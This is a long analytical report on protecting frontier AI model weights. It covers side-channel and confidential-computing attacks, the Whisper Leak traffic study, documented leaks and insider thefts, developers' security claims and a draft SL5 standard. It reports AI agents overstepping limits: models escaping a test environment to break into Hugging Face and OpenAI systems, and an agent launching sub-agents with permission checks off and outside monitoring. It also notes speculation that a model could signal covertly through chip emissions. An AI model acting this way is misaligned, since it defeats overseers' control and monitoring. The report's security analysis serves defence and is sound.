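The failed attempt on ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, cost more than $5,000 in computing. At the same cost per weight, the analysis for a trillion weights would cost about $450 million, which a state in RAND's top grade of attacker could afford. But the number of traces needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 96. Qaiss and colleagues think that better equipment and more traces probably won't be enough, and that recovering a full model would require new techniques.

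Stealing part of a model can still help a thief. In one set of experiments, a thief who had recovered the first few layers needed less data to train a working copy of the rest.

### Gladstone's claim about emissions

In the 2025 Gladstone report, Harris and Harris go well beyond these results. They judge it "plausible" that, under certain conditions, some hostile states can take weights directly through emissions or other side channels. They mention the usual counterargument, that such leaks are too slow for weights and mainly threaten encryption keys. They reply that the technology may be far more advanced than most people realise, but the text that follows is redacted.

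The only evidence they share is a live demonstration in which someone showed them how to reconstruct the structure of a small AI model from the power use of the hardware running it. The demonstration is believable, since university researchers have also recovered structure from emissions, but it did not recover any weights.

Public research supports their concern about keys. In the noise-free simulation, recovering an AES key took fewer than ten traces, while recovering even the smallest network took thousands. A key is also short enough to steal through a very slow leak. In the best public results on weights, researchers recovered 288 from a small board with a probe on the chip, and a shortlist of possible values for three more from a metre away.

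A state might still have methods that universities lack. It could use better receivers, or hide a probe in a component before delivery so that it doesn't have to pick up signals from a distance. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to stop the most capable states, assumes that they have expertise years ahead of anything public.

Former cyber operators told Harris and Harris that even private fibre links between datacenters are highly vulnerable to attack by states, using methods that are not public. Thiergart and colleagues treat as an open question whether encryption can secure long-distance links against such attackers.

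Public evidence gives no reason to believe that attackers can steal model weights by reading them from hardware or network traffic. It can't rule this out either, because a failed university experiment doesn't show what an intelligence agency can do. A developer deciding what to protect first has better evidence that its cryptographic keys are at risk.

### Confidential computing and physical access

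A developer that runs its model in someone else's datacenter has to trust people who can open the servers. Confidential computing reduces the need for that trust by using features in the chip to encrypt data in memory and isolate it from the operator's software. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed statement that the protections are on and that the machine is running the expected code. The developer checks the attestation before sending anything secret. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas of AI security.

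In autumn 2025, three experiments defeated these protections in server processors. All three required physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published *TEE.fail*, which works on the newer DDR5.

In the *TEE.fail* experiment, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and used the data it captured to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protections. The equipment cost under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). According to an account quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attack takes three minutes, and the attacker must also have taken over the kernel, the core of the server's operating system.

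The extracted keys matter for AI because an accelerator's protections can depend on the processor beside it, as Thiergart and colleagues note of Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia accelerators. *TEE.fail* reports that the keys made it possible to run AI workloads on Nvidia hardware without protection and still pass the attestation check.

A dishonest operator could exploit this to steal a model. The developer would check the attestation, believe the machine was secure and send its weights there. The operator could then copy the complete file, without having to reconstruct the weights from faint signals. The researchers didn't take a developer's weights, and a real operator would still need to get the file out of the building.

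Intel and AMD published advisories about the attack, but neither plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media. Commercial chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop, as Thiergart and colleagues point out. One reason is that the makers designed these features mainly to stop software attacks, such as those by another customer on the same machine. Another is that memory encryption that never repeats itself and detects all tampering takes up extra memory and slows the server down. Software updates also can't change a circuit board, so a maker that promised physical security might have to replace hardware each time someone found a new attack.

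The exclusion makes sense if the customer trusts the datacenter's operator, because guards and locks keep strangers away from the servers, but it is a serious gap if the customer needs protection from the operator. The attack requires physical access and control of the operating system, which are difficult for an outsider to get. They are much easier for the operator, whose technicians may already have physical access and whose administrators may control the operating system.

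Developers that rent accelerators in many places to serve their models are therefore more exposed than those that own their sites. An attestation alone doesn't prove to them that nobody has opened the server, so they also need to know who can enter the building and how the operator vets its staff. A tamper-resistant module for storing weights would address physical attack more directly, but engineers still have to design and build it. The people Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such a module eighth in importance.

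### The subject of an encrypted conversation

The clearest public evidence on surveillance, as opposed to theft, comes from an attack that needs no access to a datacenter. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but an observer can still see the size and timing of each piece.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both of Microsoft, trained software to recognise the subject of a question from those patterns. Their attack would work for anyone who can watch a user's internet traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

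The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to each of 28 models 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. The software's score combines the share of money-laundering conversations it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. It scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models leaked less, with scores of 82 to 84 percent, and Amazon's Nova models leaked less still, with scores of 71 to 78 percent.

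In real traffic, few conversations would be about the target subject. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could identify 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The projection is uncertain because the tests were small. The published percentages imply that each included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. If the software wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 5,000, most tests of that size would show no false alarms. But in real traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation, that rate would produce two false alarms per target. Since the software would catch only one target in five, there would be ten false alarms for every correct alarm. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise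 a conservative reading.

Real observers might do better than the experiment did, because the software improved with more training data and a long conversation might reveal more than the single questions in the test. They might also do worse, because real traffic is messier than traffic recorded on the researchers' own machines.

The attack recognises only subjects the observer has chosen and trained for, and it doesn't recover any words. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack, by Weiss and colleagues, that used the length of each word or word fragment to reconstruct plausible versions of the answers. The internet company Cloudflare responded by adding padding of random length.

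Harris and Harris note in a footnote that an adversary who compromised the machines running a model for national security work could monitor what the government was using the model for. Whisper Leak would reveal much less, but it wouldn't require breaking into anything. An intelligence service might find it useful to learn that engineers at a particular company had started asking about a particular technology, even if it missed most of their conversations.

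McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied. All the measurements predate the fixes.

OpenAI and Microsoft chose to add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. In a test on one model, this lowered the software's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. When the target subject is rare, even slightly less accurate software can produce many more false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical against this defence with current techniques. Sending words in larger groups also removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. Dummy messages helped too but doubled or tripled the traffic. None of the three defences stopped the leak completely.

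## Recorded thefts, leaks and break-ins at AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, states that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights appears to have become public in the year since. But people have stolen documents from AI companies, leaked weights they had permission to hold and used a model without permission. Insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing weights, but no public evidence confirms this.

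### What counts as a theft of weights

Several other losses are easy to confuse with a theft of weights. An employee or hacker may take documents about how a company builds its models. A researcher or customer may publish weights that the developer gave them. A competitor may train its own model to imitate the original model's answers, collected through the public interface, which produces a similar model without copying the weights.

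| Case | What got out | Who took it | How firmly established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 to 2023 | Over 2,000 pages on AI hardware and software | An employee | Convicted by a jury; appeals pending |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Details of its technology from staff discussions | An unidentified hacker | Press report based on unnamed sources |
| Meta, 2023 | Weights of LLaMA | Probably someone with approved access | The files are public; the leaker is unknown |
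| Mistral, 2024 | Weights of an older model | An employee of a customer | Confirmed by Mistral's chief executive |
| Mercor, 2026 | Allegedly 4 terabytes of data | A hacking group | Breach widely reported; the amount is unconfirmed |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos, but not its weights | An online group with a contractor's access | Demonstrated to reporters |

### Weights leaked by people with access

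RAND's 2024 report counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Two well-known leaks fit that description. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public message board. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unusually capable model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee.

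Neither leak required a break-in, so they are weak evidence about whether an outsider could get into a developer's servers. But they show that every organisation with a copy adds people who could release it. The damage is also permanent. A hosting site can remove the files, as Bengio and colleagues point out, but anyone who has already downloaded them can share them again.

### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

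The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. According to two unnamed people, the hacker copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems that hold and build the models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government.

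OpenAI has not published its evidence for that belief, and nobody has said publicly which ideas the hacker copied. The ideas could have been valuable even without the weights. Researchers at leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that a single insight could let an adversary train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes.

### The Google engineer

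Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. No published account of the case says that he took model weights.

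While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that describes his experience with Google's computing platform and includes the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office.

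According to the 2024 indictment, Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors as the head of Zhisuan. The first upload had taken place 19 months earlier.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding, while he was taking the files, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range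 of zero to six months.

The government is appealing the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret.

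In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money, which MiraclePlus denies, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. The State Department doesn't need to convince a jury before it imposes sanctions, so the sanctions add little to the evidence that Ding was working for the Chinese state.

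In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing he called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, even a clumsy insider could keep taking secrets from Google for almost a year.

A limit on outgoing data would not have helped much. At 3 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of text come to 6 megabytes. A cap of 13 kilobits per second, slow enough that a one-terabyte model would take 20 years to copy out, would still let those pages through in about an hour.

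### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos, which it had not released publicly because of the model's hacking ability. Members of a private online group gained access to it the same day, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which cites Bloomberg. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

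The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), so it could almost certainly use the model. It also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

The group could send requests to Mythos, but nothing suggests that it could copy the weights. It reportedly built simple websites and avoided hacking tasks to lower the risk of getting caught. The same tactic could work for a spy, because a developer may struggle to spot an intruder who behaves like an ordinary customer.

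The breach at Mercor, a recruitment company, was larger. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes, including job candidates' personal information. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up about a quarter of that. Mercor was not guarding a frontier model, but if the figure is right, a file's size does not protect it when nothing limits how much data can leave. Mercor also handles data from AI developers, so their secrets depend partly on its security.

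### Imitation through the public interface

In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3, two senior Trump administration officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" by distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own work.

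Distillation is not evidence that anyone has taken weights from a datacenter. It also leaves the developer with more evidence to investigate, since every request goes through the developer's own service.

Developers usually hide a model's reasoning traces, the steps the model writes out before answering, partly because they would help others imitate the model. The security company Xint reported that its researchers could move such traces between models by using a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) explains that this could make distillation cheaper. Xint showed that the flaw existed, but not that any Chinese company used it.

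### The claim of regular theft

The insiders' claim of regular theft by foreign states is far more serious than any of these cases. Harris and Harris, who heard it between 2022 and early 2024, name no insider, company or model. They also don't say how many people made the claim or how those people knew.

How a source knows about a theft matters most. A security engineer who had investigated it would be a much better witness than a researcher repeating office gossip. The 2025 report quotes only one remark on the subject, a running joke at one company that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. The joke is evidence that employees were worried, but "probably" suggests that they were guessing.

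The brothers say later events justified the insiders' concerns. Besides the Ding case, they cite Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, although OpenAI said it had blocked them. Their strongest example is a short cryptographic key that Chinese state hackers obtained from Microsoft, which gave them access to a much larger store of encrypted data on its cloud servers.

A former senior intelligence official also told them of undisclosed cases in which China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. If true, this shows that China stole ideas, but not that it stole model weights.

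The accusations of distillation are weak evidence against the claim, because a Chinese company that already had the weights of the best American models would have less reason to imitate them through their public interfaces. But China's intelligence services might have stolen weights and not shared them with commercial companies.

### Why silence proves little

The absence of confirmed cases is only partly reassuring, because victims do not reliably notice or report thefts. Google took 19 months to discover that an employee was copying documents. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because someone posted the files online, whereas an intelligence service would run a stolen model in private.

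Researchers are developing ways to tell whether one model derives from another, but Bengio and colleagues report that it is still an open problem to make these methods work after the model has been changed. An investigator would also need some access to the suspect model.

A company that discovers a theft may keep it quiet. OpenAI did not publicly disclose the 2023 break-in, which the public learned about from a newspaper more than a year later. Employees may be afraid to speak. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that AI companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written an internal memo criticising its security. The stated reason was leaking sensitive information.

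The law requires disclosure in only some cases. Since December 2023, American companies with publicly traded shares have had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Attorney General can delay the report for reasons of national security. The rule was not yet in force when OpenAI was broken into in 2023, and it would not have applied anyway because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares.

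Some AI companies may be forbidden to disclose a theft. If an American intelligence agency learned of one by spying on the thief, it would probably classify the information to protect its source. It could then warn the company only on condition of secrecy, or might not warn it at all. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, and Harris and Harris want the government to declassify such warnings faster.

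Still, a lack of public reports is stronger evidence against regular theft than against a single theft. Suppose each theft had a 20 percent chance of becoming public. One theft would stay secret 80 percent of the time, but ten would all stay secret only 11 percent of the time. If the chance were 5 percent, all ten would stay secret 60 percent of the time. These calculations assume that the thefts are independent, and a policy of classifying every case would make it more likely that all of them stayed secret.

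So a state has quite possibly stolen a frontier model's weights, but the insiders' claim that this happened regularly needs better evidence than the brothers have published. Even if the claim was true by early 2024, it may not be true now, since security at the companies has reportedly improved somewhat.

### Staff with ties to China

Harris and Harris write that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy and pressures them through relatives, money and property in China. Intelligence professionals told the brothers that the pressure starts with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's healthcare or career. It can escalate to confiscating property, imprisoning relatives and physically intimidating people in the United States. The brothers say some of the targets are American citizens.

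Their sources are former officials whom they don't name. One said that when a power cut left most of the Berkeley campus without internet, Chinese students panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared that their families would suffer if they didn't. The story didn't involve an AI company, and it reached the brothers third-hand, since the official was describing what a dormitory assistant had told counterintelligence staff.

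The brothers admit that public sources emphasise Chinese nationality more than ethnicity. They rely mainly on former defence and intelligence officers for the view that China gives priority to ethnicity. These officers may know of cases that governments keep secret, but outsiders can't check how common such pressure is.

The Ding prosecution fits these fears only partly. Ding was a Chinese national with permanent residence in the US, and he applied to a Chinese government programme that funds technology talent. But prosecutors said he was seeking a senior job and investment for his own company, and the published accounts of the trial mention no threats against his family. The case shows that an insider may take secrets to China for personal gain, without being coerced.

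The main objection to treating people with Chinese ancestry as suspects is that it unjustly penalises them for their family background. Anyone whom China threatens through a relative is also a victim, even if they go on to spy. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme of prosecutions aimed at Chinese economic espionage. It ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. A month earlier, prosecutors had dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom they had accused of hiding ties to China.

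Ancestry is also a poor way to find spies. Suppose 1,000 employees in the industry have family in China and five of them pass on secrets. Suspecting the whole group would put 995 innocent people under suspicion and miss every leaker without family there.

Broad suspicion would also drive talent away from American companies. A senior researcher at a leading AI company told Harris and Harris that well over half of researchers at such companies were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. The brothers call Chinese researchers "invaluable" and acknowledge a direct trade-off between security and technical talent. A researcher who leaves because of constant suspicion might join a Chinese competitor and take along the know-how the company wanted to protect.

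Harris and Harris want the government to find a way to vet and hire more foreign researchers rather than exclude them, although they expect some to fail the checks. Limits that apply to every employee avoid much of the unfairness. For example, if no employee can copy weights on their own, a foreign government gains less by threatening any one person's family.

### AI agents as insiders

A developer's own AI model can also act like an insider. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking ability, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*. The models also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). There is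 no public report that they copied weights. Such behaviour can be hard to find afterwards. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists weight exfiltration among the risks of using advanced models inside a company. Developers should therefore consider their AI agents as well as their employees when deciding who can access their weights.

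## Security against theft: what developers report and what the strictest standard demands

Anthropic says it designed its defences to stop criminals and commercial spies from stealing its weights. It does not claim to stop skilled insiders or the most capable states, and it says no other frontier developer can do so. In March 2026 a group of security specialists published a draft standard meant to stop both. A developer that followed it would keep its most capable models on a network with no outside connections, in rooms built like those that hold secret intelligence. The group wants developers to be able to adopt the standard by 2028 or 2029, but current accelerators lack some of the features it requires.

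### The attackers Anthropic claims to stop

Anthropic sets its security requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. It protects its most powerful models at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on its own scale that doesn't correspond exactly to RAND's SL3. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic judged ASL-3 security by whether the weights were highly protected against non-state attackers, so a company could meet the standard without being able to keep out an intelligence service.

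The same version covered fewer insiders than earlier ones, which had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, including ordinary employees whom a foreign government has bribed or threatened. ASL-3 therefore requires less on this point than RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

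Anthropic described its defences again in a 186-page Risk Report in August 2026. According to an analysis on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company counts criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies among the attackers it should stop. It excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that combine several newly discovered software flaws. It is unclear whether Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, would count as a sophisticated insider, since a judge called his theft feeble but Google took 19 months to notice it.

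The report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved software may run. Anthropic redacted caveats to six of the ten without saying which six, so any of the ten may have an undisclosed caveat.

Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because it thinks attackers are improving faster than defences. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and makes distillation harder, since these precautions leave fewer alternatives for somebody who wants the model without its safeguards. This probably matters less for a state, which may want the weights even if it has alternatives.

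Anthropic also has to guard models that it never sells. It said that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A thief might prefer one of these to any model on the market.

### Goals without guarantees

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In the recommendations, Anthropic names RAND's SL4 and calls for protection against insiders, including the chief executive, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

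In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of datacenters because it is now building its own. It expects to remain highly protected against most attackers but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". The policy describes such goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

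### Who has checked

No outside organisation appears to have published a check of Anthropic's weight security. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's February 2026 Risk Report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different chapter. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. That test is relevant because an agent could steal weights, but it doesn't show how well the company would resist a foreign hacker.

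Outside reviewers could make a more thorough check. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The reviewers would need internal documents, because only about two of the February report's more than 100 pages cover weight security, judging by its table of contents.

The August report describes two incidents that tested the defences only indirectly. In one, in April, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that let them use several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. This is probably the unauthorised use of Mythos that Bloomberg had reported. Anthropic said nobody reached the weights, but the contractors came in through a supplier's systems, so they may never have encountered the controls that protect them.

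In the other incident, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. The company found out because one agent deleted a large number of jobs. Copying a file would have left no such sign. Anthropic has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

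Anthropic's documents describe its own controls, so they can't show how well OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI protect their weights. The public evidence on the industry as a whole is mostly estimates.

### Outside estimates of the levels met

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, estimated in a talk on 30 May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, while others were at a much lower level. She relied on her own judgement because the companies don't publish their levels, and she didn't say which developers were ahead or behind.

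She also said some researchers still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, although she expected the practice to decline. A developer with even one copy of its weights on a laptop would not meet SL3, even if its datacenter did.

The table compares her estimate with Anthropic's statements and two earlier judgements.

| Date | Source | Attackers covered or level met | Not covered | Basis |
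|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | RAND | No developer able to reach SL5 | Does not apply | Interviews with experts |
| April 2025 | Harris and Harris | Developers at least 18 to 24 months from SL4 | Does not apply | One unnamed expert |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Non-state attackers | Sophisticated insiders; insiders compromised by a state | Company policy |
| 30 May 2025 | Thiergart | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | Does not apply | Personal estimate |
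| 22 February 2026 | Anthropic | "Most attackers" | No assured level against future attackers | Company statement |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic, according to ai.rud.is | Criminals, political hackers, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders; states using new combinations of flaws | Company statement with redactions |

Anthropic's statements are fairly consistent with the estimates. In August 2026, it claimed to stop roughly the attackers covered by SL3, except sophisticated insiders. That is close to where Thiergart placed most of the industry 15 months earlier, although Anthropic may have improved a lot within the same level.

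All of these judgements could be too generous. Developers lack governments' classified threat intelligence, as Bengio and colleagues note, so a company may not know about the methods it would have to stop.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to make the highest of RAND's security levels achievable. Its participants include decision-makers from AI companies, datacenter operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They say this doesn't imply endorsement, so it doesn't commit either company to following the document.

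The draft assumes an attacker of RAND's top grade, with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, and access that its government has built up over decades. $1 billion is about 3 percent of what Epoch AI estimates the Abilene campus cost.

Each developer would decide which of its models need this protection. The task force mainly has in mind a company close to automating AI research, which could gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

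This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A developer would need many other controls.

### An isolated network and weight enclaves

The protected models would run on a network with no connection to the internet, so a hacker would need an insider, a compromised component or physical access to break in. But customers couldn't use the models, because nothing on the network may be open to the public.

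Inside this network, the weights are kept in weight enclaves, isolated zones that contain as little software as possible. Code can run in an enclave only after passing tests and receiving a cryptographic signature, which makes it harder for an attacker to introduce a program that reads the weights. Research experiments designed by a model run on confined machines outside the enclave.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave, so copying a whole model would take impractically long even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues want each developer to set the limit based on the size of its model. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much bigger than the outputs that need to leave. To reduce those outputs, a developer could delete the model's reasoning before sending its answer, or send only a plan for weaker models to carry out.

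The limit does little to protect research ideas, which depend mainly on the isolated network and the secure rooms.

### Secure rooms and shielding

Everyone who works on the isolated network would have to do so inside a "Red Zone", built to an applicable subset of ICD 705, the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Soundproofing would stop people outside from overhearing conversations, and entrances would have two interlocking doors so that an intruder can't follow an employee in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be banned.

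Shielding around the zone keeps radio signals in, and special power equipment stops eavesdroppers from learning anything from the electricity supply. The racks inside weight enclaves need a second layer of shielding that cuts signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion. In open air, signal power falls by that much between one metre and about 100 kilometres from the source.

Public experiments have recovered very few weights from radio signals, so this requirement is mostly a precaution against secret methods. It would also protect encryption keys. Thiergart and colleagues also give a more speculative reason, which is that an advanced AI model might vary a chip's emissions to communicate secretly. They have not yet decided whether the racks need the full 100 decibels.

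### Vetting staff

The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. All staff would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the two highest levels would be interviewed, as would their referees. Staff at the third level and above would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

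Only people at the highest level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people would always have to be present. This should stop an employee bribed or threatened by a foreign government from acting alone. But keeping two authorised people there around the clock would take at least nine, each working a 40-hour week. Repair technicians would also need escorts. With 100,000 accelerators, something fails about 80 times a day. If a quarter of those failures each required an hour's visit by a technician, the escorts would spend 20 hours a day on them. A developer would have to authorise more people, though some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen.

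The bigger weakness is that private employers can't use government records to vet their staff. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough against this attacker. They are also unsure whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring they want, or how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard.

Rejecting foreign citizens would be impractical. In Thiergart's informal assessment, they make up a very high proportion of technical staff, perhaps including people in critical jobs whom the companies couldn't replace. She argued that ordinary US clearances are too slow and that the industry therefore needs a new system that admits anyone who wants to help and can pass its checks. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted also want governments and companies to develop vetting suited to AI work. This support is only partly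 independent, because Gekker and two of his co-authors also contributed to the draft standard.

### Suppliers, data and chips

A developer following the draft would keep a list of its suppliers, hold subcontractors to the same rules and inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays. It would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. It would encrypt each link between sites with two devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic.

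The draft treats outside data as another kind of supply, because someone could have altered it to corrupt a model or planted hidden instructions in it. All such data would first go to a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best current screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

Accelerators may be the hardest parts to obtain. The draft calls for chips that decrypt weights only internally, encrypt everything they send to each other, resist physical tampering and block access by the server around them, even if an attacker controls it. Current chips offer only some of these protections, and even Nvidia's Blackwell relies partly on the neighbouring processor.

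Current accelerators also can't prevent an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC checks that tasks run in an approved order. Alternatively, a developer could allow only a small set of programs that it has verified. This wouldn't require new chips but could complicate the software.

A developer can't add most of these features to a chip it has already bought. Chipmakers have to include them in the design before it goes to the factory, and developing them takes years.

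### Slower research and training confined to one site

The draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so researchers couldn't experiment with the model in a live session. If each change took an hour to be tested and signed by someone else, a researcher who makes ten small changes a day would spend ten hours waiting. This would particularly affect people who study how models work internally, because they need direct access to the weights. Some of that research is meant to make models safer.

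Thiergart acknowledged in her talk that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would make AI research prohibitively unproductive, and that few leading engineers would move to a datacenter in the desert. The later draft would let engineers work instead from a secure office, for example in San Francisco, over an encrypted link. But the task force doesn't know whether such links can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

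Anthropic is trying to measure how much extreme security reduces productivity. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes small prototypes of its main systems under such security. The company has run real workloads in them but has not published a figure for the slowdown.

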